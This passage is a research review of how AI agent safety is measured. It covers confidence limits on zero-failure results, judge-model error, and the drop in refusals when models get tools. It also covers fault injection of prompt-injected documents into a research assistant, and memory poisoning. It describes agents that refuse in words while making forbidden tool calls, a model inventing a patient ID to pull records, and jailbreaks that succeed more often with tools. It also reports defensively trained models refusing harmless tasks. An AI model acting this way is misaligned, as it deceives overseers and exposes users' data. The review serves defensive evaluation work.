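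Many tests are far smaller. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) lists tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did no damage in 8 runs, and gives an upper limit of 36.9% on the damage rate for each. For tasks with 16 runs and no damage, the limit is 20.6%. These limits are higher than the 31% and 17% that the formula gives because they are the upper ends of two-sided intervals. By either calculation, eight runs without damage cannot rule out that the agent does damage in a quarter of its runs.

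The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that repeated runs of an agent often are not. Letta's zero, for example, comes from 31 task sequences, each run once with each of four attack goals, for a total of 124 runs. If all 124 are independent, up to 2.4% of such runs could still go wrong. If the four runs on a sequence always turn out the same way, there are only 31 independent observations, and the limit rises to about 9%. New cases therefore usually add more information than repeats of old ones.

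A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety if some of the attacks never reached the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing tests so that undelivered attacks cannot count as results. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* reports the share of runs in which the planted text reached the agent. If only 150 of 300 attacks reach the agent and none succeed, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 2%, not 1%.

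Published results of zero are hard to compare for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines a few zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI ran one task repeatedly. Anthropic counted tasks, making 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Some reports give a percentage with no denominator or rounding rule, so "0%" could mean a few failures in a thousand.

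### Averages and worst cases

An average shows how much harm to expect over many runs like those in the test, while a worst case shows whether a harm can happen at all. Ghosh and colleagues found a large gap between the two in NVIDIA's research assistant, an agent that searches documents and the web and writes a report. They scored attacks from 0 (failure) to 1 (full success). After they told the model in the last step to leave out unrelated links and text, the average score for attacks that try to insert such content fell by about half, but at least one attack in every scenario still scored 1.

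For accidents like the calendar leak, the average is usually more informative, because ordinary users don't go looking for the worst possible request. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually find something close to the worst case. But the worst case found depends on the number of attempts, because a rare failure is more likely to appear over repeated runs. Ghosh and colleagues ran each scenario 105 times, and a shorter search might have missed some successful attacks. Testers should report the number of attempts with every worst case, and compare worst cases only when the searches were equally long.

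### When the judge is wrong

Testers with thousands of runs to score usually rely on a judge model. Ghosh and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with human scorers on 99 of the research assistant's reports, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge gave the same score as people in 76.8% of cases and came within half a point in 98%. Its mean score was 0.27, and the human mean was 0.30.

The means are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The judge scored 9 reports higher than people did and 14 lower. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant bias, but with a sample of 99, the judge could plausibly understate the mean score by up to about 0.08 or overstate it by up to about 0.02. The exact agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. With a human mean of 0.30, as many as 70% of the reports could have had a score of 0, so a judge that always answered 0 might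 have agreed with people almost as often.

How far judge errors shift a reported rate depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Applied to harm, sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless runs that it passes. Then

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

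Take an invented judge that flags 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

| True rate of harm | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 56% |

When harm is rare, most flagged runs are false alarms. If a safeguard halves the true rate of harm from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls by only about an eighth. NVIDIA's judge slightly understated risk in a sample with fairly high average risk, but it could easily overstate the risk of a well-defended agent, because any error it makes on a harmless report is upwards.

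Lee and colleagues correct for this by solving the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the invented judge reports a rate of 6.7%, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 2%. Testers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have also scored, which adds uncertainty. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 such cases are needed to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of ten points is far too wide for a harm that occurs in 2% of runs.

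The correction can also make results worse if testers reuse it for a different model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measured judging quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Builders who swap an agent's model should therefore check the judge again.

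Attacks make the judge's task even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks on open-weight models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually difficult because it contained only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Both the judges and the models were also fairly old. The study also identifies a problem that better judges would reduce but not eliminate. Some attacks generate up to 10,000 outputs for one request and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would flag about 100 of the 10,000 even if all of them were harmless.

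Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an older test in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge.

Testers can avoid much of this trouble when a program can check the outcome directly. For example, a program can check a database to see whether a payment went to the wrong account, but people still need to judge the wording of the calendar agent's emails.

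### Which reliability measures concern safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups. Four measure consistency, meaning whether repeated runs have similar results, actions and costs. Three measure robustness to faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Another three measure how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Only the remaining two, compliance and harm severity, directly concern safety.

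Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. Harm severity covers only the tasks with a violation. A judge model rates the worst violation in each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1), and the measure is 1 minus the average rating. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

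They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. That is a sound reason, but the combined safety score has a milder form of the same weakness, as three invented agents show:

| Tasks with a violation | Severity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Low | 0.95 |
| 10% | Medium | 0.95 |
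| 5% | High | 0.95 |

Few companies would consider these agents equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues also chart the number of violations at each level of severity, which is more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

Some of the other ten measures can mislead a reader who takes them as evidence of safety. For example, consistency of results is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that fails every time also scores 1. By the same logic, an agent that leaked the appointment in every run would be perfectly consistent.

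Robustness to faults is the closest of the twelve metrics to the linking probability, because the testers inject faults into tool calls and compare the agent's success with and without them. But it measures lost success rather than harm, so an agent that stops and reports a broken tool scores the same as one that makes up the missing data and gets the task wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, though the models became much more accurate. Safety improved more clearly, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. In the customer service test, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. A judge model scored the violations. The researchers did not test attacks.

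That test ran each model five times on each of 26 tasks, for 130 runs per model. A model with no severe violations in those runs could still have a true rate as high as 2.3% if the runs are independent, or about 11% if all five runs of a task always turn out the same. The results therefore support the claim that newer models break fewer rules more strongly than the claim that severe violations have become rare.

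*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) builds on this work and recommends keeping the measures separate and having testers set a minimum for each before the first run. It also recommends measuring the rate at which safeguards block prohibited actions and the time an agent takes to return to a safe state. Testers need enough runs to show that an agent meets each minimum. If a bank requires 99% compliance, its testers need about 300 independent runs without a violation to show it with 95% confidence, or about 470 runs if one of them breaks a rule.

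## Experiments that put the same model in a chat and in an agent

A builder choosing a model for an agent can usually find out how often it refuses harmful requests in a chat. To test whether it refuses as often once it has tools, researchers give the same model the same requests in a chat and in an agent. If nothing else changes, any difference in refusal rate must come from the setting.

In practice, more than the move from chat to agent often changes. Researchers may reword the requests to mention the tools, or score the chat by the model's words and the agent by its tool calls. They may also look only at requests that the model refused once in the chat, some of which it would have accepted on a second try. Refusals fall when models get tools, often steeply, but the drop varies widely between models, and the most striking figures come from a single model or an unfavourable condition.

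### Adding the agent's context piece by piece

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) came closest to holding everything else fixed. The researchers gave eight open-weight models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set that supplies tools for each task, and kept the wording of the tasks the same in four settings. In the chat setting, the model had no tools and answered in text. The researchers then added instructions that encouraged tool use, still without any tools. Next they listed the tools for the task but told the model to reply in text, and finally they told it to carry out the task. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each model refused.

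| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools listed, reply in text | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
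| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Agent instructions alone made little consistent difference to refusals. Listing the tools lowered refusals in every model, even though the models were told to reply in text, and accounted for 23–62% of the total drop. Telling the models to act accounted for the rest.

A model's refusal rate in a chat is a poor predictor of its refusal rate as an agent. Qwen3-32B refuses slightly more often than Gemma-4-12B in a chat, but when both have tools and are told to act, Gemma refuses 78% of the tasks and Qwen refuses under 30%.

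Rodríguez and colleagues scored the chats with a judge model and the agents with a program that looked for calls to the relevant tools. An agent that tried to comply but called the wrong tool would apparently count as refusing, so the true drop in refusals may be larger. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason before they act.

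Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, report an even starker result, with refusals falling from 58% in a chat to 3% in an agent. Both figures are for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which also had the largest drop of the eight models above. It is a small model from 2024, so the result illustrates an extreme case rather than a typical one.

The useful part of their study is the search for a cause. An agent's prompt differs from a chat prompt in three ways: it has a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and specifications that list each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Pan and colleagues added these one at a time. They did not count refusals at each step but measured a signal inside the model. Earlier research had found that the average internal activation for harmful requests differs from the average for benign ones along a particular direction,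 r, and that moving a model along this direction makes it refuse more or less. A request with activation h then has a refusal score of

s = h · r / |r|

The table shows how well this score, with r taken from chats, separates harmful requests from benign ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
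| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same format with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The specifications lowered scores the most. Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.136, but they measured it against the chat scores, so it includes the effect of the tool-use instructions. The specifications alone account for about 0.10. Chat prompts of similar length scored much better, so the specifications' length does not explain the drop.

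The format seems to matter more than the content. Specifications normally come in JSON, a data format of brackets and labelled fields. The score recovered almost completely when the researchers rewrote them as plain text with the same information, but hardly improved when they kept the JSON and replaced the words with nonsense. Pan and colleagues suggest that training repeatedly pairs this format with taking action, so the format becomes a cue to act.

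To check that the signal affects behaviour, they subtracted the format's average effect from Llama's activations while it ran as an agent. At moderate strength this raised the refusal rate from 5% to 47.5%, but at higher strengths the model mostly produced unusable output.

They also built a safeguard, SafeKeep, in which the model first judges the request with the specifications in plain text and sees the usual format only if it finds the request safe. A control version makes the same judgement with the usual format. These are the percentages of harmful AgentHarm tasks that each agent refused:

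| Model | No safeguard | Judgement with usual format | Judgement with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 |

The case against the format is strong for the two small open-weight models, where the format makes a very large difference, but weak for the commercial models. For Gemini, most of the gain comes simply from having a separate judgement. With plain text, GPT-5.4 mini refused fewer harmful tasks but handled more tasks correctly when benign ones are included.

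### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for runs in which the agent declines in its final message but has already made the forbidden tool call. They had no separate chat setting, so their numbers do not measure a drop from chat to agent. They tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with mock tools in six regulated fields such as medicine and law, and collected 17,420 usable runs.

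When the system prompt told the agent to verify that each action was authorised, 219 runs still combined a refusal with a forbidden call, about 5% of the attack runs with that prompt. The highest rate of forbidden calls among runs with a refusal was for GPT-5.2 with a prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude's rate with the same prompt was 7%.

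These numbers need careful interpretation because the final message comes after the tool calls. An agent may look up a patient's records, recognise the problem and decline to pass them on. The lookup may still be a breach, but this is better than declining and then exporting the records. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that they cannot always tell these cases apart.

Cartagena and Teixeira also conclude that Claude's good results come mainly from avoiding tools. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of attack runs, against 21–33% for the other models, but in 74% of runs it called no tools. Among runs with at least one call, all six models did about equally badly. Their conclusion may be too harsh, because calling nothing is often the right response to a request for forbidden data. A better test would be whether the model still uses its tools for legitimate work.

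Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, ran that comparison on seven small open-weight models with a tool that fetches a web page. The models fetched the page for 95–100% of harmless requests and for 8–90% of harmful ones, so some of them distinguish between the two. But a model can do harm without the tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, yet it gave a harmful answer to 67% of them, mostly from what it had learned in training. In about a third of the harmful calls across the seven models, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

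Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, did include a chat. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and a pushier, jailbreak-style request. Fixed rules decided which calls were unsafe. Their main measure is

divergence = requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools / requests refused in chat

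| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, normal request | Divergence, pushy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |

The upper end of Gupta and colleagues' range, 66%, is for one model under pressure. With normal requests, the range is 10–52%. Pressure made less difference than one might expect, and Gemma did slightly better under pressure.

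In one healthcare case, a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without an access request. The model replied that it could not do this and asked for the patient's ID, but in the same turn it called the record tool with a made-up ID and requested protected health information. No tool was running, so the test could not show whether a real database would have returned a stranger's record or an error.

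Gupta and colleagues reworded the requests, so the tool versions name particular tools and the chat versions do not. Some of the divergence may come from this difference in wording, and some may come from chance. If a model refuses a certain request in 70% of chats, then after one refusal it would comply in a second, identical chat 30% of the time. Running every chat prompt twice would show how much divergence there is without tools.

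### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether a weakened refusal signal causes the unsafe calls. They measured each model's refusal score as Pan and colleagues had done. The score was lower with tools than in the chat in four of the five models, and in all five a low score predicted an unsafe call fairly well. They then reran the prompts with tools but reset the score to its value in the matching chat:

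new h = h + (s in chat − s with tools) × r / |r|

The intervention stopped only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models: 13% in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. This suggests that the weaker signal is not the whole explanation in those models. In Gemma it stopped 90%, but Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls in that test. Llama's result is hard to interpret because its rate of unsafe calls before the intervention was 61% in this test and 29% in the main experiment.

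The signal affects whether a model acts much more than how carefully it acts. Where the intervention worked, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. Pushing the signal further eventually removed nearly all unsafe calls, but the models then stopped doing legitimate work or produced nonsense.

The researchers may also not have found the right signal in every model. Removing it from Command R halved refusals in chats, as expected, but removing it from Qwen and Gemma made them refuse more. A single direction may be too crude a description of refusal in those models. If so, the failure to restore safe behaviour shows little about why it was lost.

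Rodríguez and colleagues propose instead that the model still recognises harm but has a higher threshold for refusing when it has tools. A direction learned from chats still separated harmful tool requests from benign ones, with scores of 0.76–0.91 on the scale used above. But at the same internal reading of harm, models refused less often when they had tools. The difference was largest in the third of requests that the model represented as least harmful, where refusal rates were 43–98 percentage points lower with tools.

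This account fits the other findings quite well. Pan and colleagues separated harmful from benign requests better in Llama when they derived the direction from agent prompts (0.834) instead of chats (0.740), which suggests that some of the information had moved rather than disappeared. The effect may not require tools that can do damage. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that read images and use tools such as zooming refuse dangerous requests less well than the same kind of model without tools.

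Refusals are also easier to break when the model has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues ran the same automated attack, with the same budget, on requests that a model had refused in both settings. In the chat, the attack broke no refusals from either Llama-3.1-70B or Gemma-4-12B. With tools, it broke all of Llama's refusals and 20% of Gemma's.

### An earlier claim about agent-only weaknesses

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Gap* that, beyond a drop in refusals, some weaknesses exist only in agents and can't be found by testing the model on its own. Their system, AgentSeer, splits an agent's run into actions that a tester can attack one by one. They used it on a six-agent assistant for analysing an online shop's sales, with GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the models.

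The headline figure, that attacks succeed 24–60% more often when an agent is calling a tool, is a relative increase. For GPT-OSS the success rate was 46% with tool calls and 37% without, and for Gemini it was 24% and 15%. The difference is 9 percentage points for both models, and Gemini's relative increase is larger only because its rate without tool calls was lower. Both rates were measured inside the agent, so the figure does not compare an agent with a chat.

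A more serious problem with the evidence for agent-only weaknesses is that the agent and the model on its own did not face the same attack. Wicaksono and colleagues began with 50 harmful objectives, of which GPT-OSS refused 38 outright and Gemini 44. An automated attack of up to four rounds on each model alone then succeeded with 15 of these on GPT-OSS and 22 on Gemini. The researchers retried the failed objectives inside the agent, and some succeeded. But this second attack had five rounds, and the attacking program could read the agent's conversation, tool results and memory.

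Extra attempts alone would produce some successes. If each round had an independent 10% chance of working, whether on the model or the agent, four rounds on the model would succeed for 34% of the objectives, and five more on the agent would succeed for 41% of the rest. To find weaknesses that exist only in the agent, the researchers would have to give the model alone the same extra rounds.

Some attacks worked less well inside the agent. When the researchers took prompts that had succeeded against the model alone and inserted them as user messages, 57% worked on GPT-OSS and 28% on Gemini. When they inserted the prompts as tool results, none worked on Gemini. The researchers had picked these prompts because they had worked once, and some would have failed on a second try in the chat too, so the lower rates don't establish that the agent is safer in this respect.

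### Much of the gap appears before any tool runs

These experiments are good evidence that a chat test cannot replace an agent test, but weaker evidence for end-to-end testing than they may seem. Gupta and colleagues ran no tools, and Rodríguez and colleagues needed only the tool calls that the models requested. Much of the gap between chat and agent results is therefore a model-level hazard, which testers can find with little effort by putting tool specifications into the prompt and checking which calls the model requests.

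A model's maker can't do all of this testing for the agent's builder, because the results depend on the builder's own prompt and tools. In Cartagena and Teixeira's attack runs, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls 16% of the time when the system prompt encouraged tool use and 73% when it stressed authorisation. A builder who changes a few sentences in the prompt may need to run the test again.

Other hazards appear only when an agent is running. Gupta and colleagues used a minimal harness with no memory or planning. Cartagena and Teixeira's mock tools returned data for up to ten rounds, but they returned everything regardless of the query and had no logins or real consequences. Each run began with a single user message. Cartagena and Teixeira applied their rules to one call at a time, so they would miss a harmful result that an agent assembled from several permitted calls. AgentSeer's assistant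 had memory and several agents, but it was a single workflow.

All of these studies also start from a harmful request or an attack. Nobody asked the calendar agent for anything harmful, so it had nothing to refuse. A model could refuse every harmful request, both in a chat and as an agent, and still tell Bob about the clinic.

### Enforce limits outside the model, or train the model for tools?

The gap has led researchers to opposite conclusions about what to do. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training models to refuse is the wrong approach for agents. Harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it. Whether deleting an account is harmful depends on what the user authorised. If auth(a) is the authority that an action a uses and A is the authority that the user granted, the action is acceptable in this respect only if

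auth(a) ⊆ A

Li and Zhao say that A is missing from the text the model reads, so training cannot teach the model to respect it. Software outside the model has to store A and check each call against it. They also see this external check as a reason to remove defences from the model.

Li and Zhao's most striking evidence comes from a model that its developers had trained to reject prompt injections. It passed a standard test, but it carried out 78% of hidden instructions to delete accounts when those instructions lacked the usual warning signs. The version without this training refused. In other experiments, models with such training failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. Both results come from a single paper, their own earlier work. The results show that some defensive training does harm, but other training methods may work better.

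The argument is weakest where it claims that the model cannot see what the user has authorised, because a builder can often write this into the prompt. When Cartagena and Teixeira told agents to check authorisation, all six models made forbidden calls less often, and the share of attack runs in which Claude made none rose from 80% to 95%. Where nobody can state the limits of a task in advance, an external checker has the same problem as the model. Li and Zhao list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an open problem.

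The claim that training gives no guarantee is better supported. Even with the authorisation prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 27% of attack runs. Blocking such calls from outside the model reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points with a neutral prompt, though the models still attempted the calls about as often as before.

An external check may also be necessary because models sometimes assume that one exists. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it but still requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it should "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". A check blocked the requests in that run, but they would have gone through in an agent without one.

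There is also direct evidence that training can reduce harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with normal answers, none of which included tool calls. Harmful page requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, while these models still fetched the page for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four lost some or all of their ability to use the tool properly. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so this is a pilot result. Li and Zhao could also reply that the harm here lies in the text the model writes afterwards, a kind of harm they agree a model can learn to avoid.

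Newer methods train models directly on actions. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a method that trains models to plan, check the plan, and then act or refuse. A judge model compares pairs of whole trajectories, and training rewards the better one. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviews several similar methods and notes that they mostly cover tools with named functions and arguments. An agent's clicks on a screen give the trainer much less information, because the same click can have almost any effect.

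It is hard to say whether the gap has narrowed in newer models. In Rodríguez and colleagues' comparison, the two Gemma 4 models from 2026 lost 16 and 27 percentage points, far less than the 84 points lost by Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024. But Llama-3.1-70B, from the same year, lost only 28, so the improvement may be due as much to a model's size or maker as to its age. Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini refused about 40% of harmful tasks as agents, more than the older models that Pan and colleagues tested, but their gap can't be calculated without matching chat figures.

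Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) gives reason not to assume steady progress. In single-turn chats, the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Claude Opus 5. As an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It also helped with legitimate and dual-use security work most often, so its low refusal rate may partly reflect a choice to refuse less. It resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5. Because the chat and agent tests used different requests, they do not measure how much the model's behavior differs between the two settings. Measuring that would require giving Opus 5.5 the same requests in a chat and in a coding agent, and scoring both by the same rule.

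## Experiments that trace a fault through a running agent

Giving a model the same request in a chat and in an agent shows only how much the model's behaviour changes. To find out what the other parts of the agent do with its output, testers can use fault injection, which means putting a known fault into one connection of a working agent and measuring its effect at each later part. When researchers from NVIDIA and Lakera did this with an AI research assistant, malicious text from outside documents lost more than half its effect on the way to the final report, while harmful requests from the user lost none.

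Developers also face the reverse task of finding which step caused a run to fail. The best current method identifies the exact step in about half the cases in the best-known dataset. For long runs, accuracy is closer to a quarter.

### Why the fault goes in halfway

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the method with an attacker who adds a poisoned document to the collection that an AI research assistant searches. The document contains instructions to put a malicious link in the assistant's report. The attack works only if the search finds the document, a ranking program places it near the top, the model follows the instructions when it summarises the results, and the link remains in the final report. A tester who plants the document and reads only the report tests all four steps at once. If the link is missing, the tester can't tell whether the model refused the instructions or never received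 them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds the document 10% of the time, the ranking program passes it on in half of those cases, the model then follows the document's instructions 60% of the time, and 40% of the links survive. The attack succeeds in 10% × 50% × 60% × 40% = 1.2% of attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 30% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the model is safe. If the tester inserts the text directly into the ranked search results, the attack succeeds in 60% × 40% = 24% of attempts. If the company later installs a search engine that finds the document every time, the original attack's success rate would rise from 1.2% to 12%, although the model hasn't changed.

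Ghosh and colleagues treat the agent as a network whose parts pass text to one another. An injection probe intercepts the text at one connection and adds the attack. Evaluation probes at later parts read the output and score how far the attack has succeeded. The method also saves testers from having to write a document that wins a search engine's ranking, which may be useless after the engine's next update.

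The 24% is only the chance of harm once the malicious text has arrived. To estimate the overall risk, testers also need to know how often the text arrives, which requires testing the parts they skipped. Fault injection is therefore better for finding which part is weak than for estimating the overall risk.

### What happened in NVIDIA's research assistant

The assistant searches a user's documents and the web, summarises what it finds, revises the summary with further searches, and writes a final report. Ghosh and colleagues tested it in 22 scenarios. In eight, the user asked for something harmful, such as information on making methamphetamine or the personal details of Amazon employees. In the other 14, the user wanted a harmless report on cystic fibrosis or Amazon's finances, and the testers added malicious text to the search results, for example to get phishing links, false figures or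 biased medical advice into the report.

Each scenario had 21 attacks. People wrote the first ones, and an attack program from Lakera produced variants. The researchers ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored each run from 0 to 1 at three points: the first summary, the revised summary and the final report.

For malicious text from outside, the mean score fell from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. The last two steps each removed about a third of the risk that reached them, which is useful but about half the reduction the paper reports. Ghosh and colleagues write that these steps reduced the risk by 68% and 65%, but those percentages appear to be the shares of risk that remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 = 0.17. Reductions of 68% and 65% would have left only 0.38 × 0.32 × 0.35 = 0.04.

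For requests from the user, the mean score rose from 0.42 to 0.44, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as amplification, but the evidence for that is weak. Even if all 840 runs were independent, each mean could be off by about 0.03. The difference between the means may be more precise, because both come from the same runs, but the paper gives no interval for it. The runs also cover only eight scenarios, four of them about methamphetamine, and a rise of 0.16 in one scenario with no change in the others would produce the whole effect. The change is also smaller than the 0.03 gap between the judge model's mean score and the human one.

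The paper also reports that the revision step reduced the risk from user requests by 8%. If that is right, the mean fell to about 0.39 before it rose, so the risk did not build up steadily. The data do indicate that the later steps gave no overall protection against the user's own requests.

The drop for outside text is much better supported. The mean drop across the 14 scenarios was 0.21, and no scenario's score can drop by more than 1, so at least three scenarios must have contributed, and probably many more did.

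A likely reason for the difference is that each revision brings the report closer to what the user asked for. The model tends to drop a stray link because it has nothing to do with cystic fibrosis, but keeps harmful material when that material is the topic. The two groups of scenarios also involved different harms, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the text came from. To isolate it, testers would have to send the same harmful instruction once through the user's request and once through a document.

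### Adding defences

An attack succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some with very low mean scores. Ghosh and colleagues first tried to defend against the attacks with the instruction to leave out unrelated links and text. This halved the mean score in the four scenarios they chose but left the worst case unchanged.

In a further experiment, the researchers sent the assistant 2,200 harmful requests disguised as scientific research topics. Without added defences, 24.0% succeeded. After they added a small model to screen the final report and safety rules to the prompts of the earlier steps, 3.7% succeeded. The second figure is for both defences together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. How safe the assistant looks also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The undefended assistant looked far less safe in the first experiment, where the methamphetamine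 requests had a mean score of about 0.6 at all three measuring points.

### Limits of the study

The assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps, so every fault passes the same measuring points. An agent that chooses its own next step might respond to a fault by calling a different tool, asking the user or stopping. Testers would then have to follow each run along its own path, and some paths would be too rare to measure well.

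Its tools can only search and read, so the worst outcome is a harmful report, which a person may still notice before acting on it. In an agent that can send payments, the first step that carries out a malicious instruction might do the damage, and dropping the instruction from a later summary would not help. The decline from 0.38 to 0.17 is therefore not evidence that long pipelines are safer in general.

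The first experiment also did not measure usefulness. Ghosh and colleagues say that the defences caused little loss in completed tasks in the further experiment, but they give no figure. Finally, they planted attacks rather than accidental mistakes, and the two may spread differently.

### Faults that stay in memory

Two of NVIDIA's scenarios are classed as memory poisoning, but in both the testers put false facts into the search results of a single run, so there was no later session for the fault to affect.

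Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo experiments followed a planted instruction across sessions. With all five memory systems, the agent acted on the instruction at least once in a larger share of task sequences than of single tasks. Each further task that uses a poisoned memory gives the agent another chance to act on it, whereas further steps in NVIDIA's pipeline made it more likely that the malicious text would be dropped. A fault that looks minor in any single task can therefore become likely to cause harm over a month of use, unless it is removed from the memory.

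### Errors that pass from one agent to another

A malicious instruction could also spread if it contains a command for each agent to copy it into its own output. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "viral infection" in their survey of agent security, *From Thinker to Society*, and argue that the dangers of a group of agents are more than the sum of those of single agents.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a simple version, in which the planted text told the assistant to repeat it at every step. The attack never fully succeeded in 105 runs. The true success rate could still be as high as 2.8% if the runs were independent, or about 13% if all five runs of an attack always turn out the same. The assistant summarises at every step, which tends to remove text of this kind, so agents that forward each other's messages in full would be a harder test.

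Ordinary mistakes can spread without any instruction, because later agents routinely use earlier results. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table with all the necessary information. At step 16, another agent misread it, leaving out the film in tenth place and including the one below it. At step 19, the system answered that there were five films, but there were six. A test of the browsing agent would have found nothing wrong, and the final step only repeated the mistake made at step 16.

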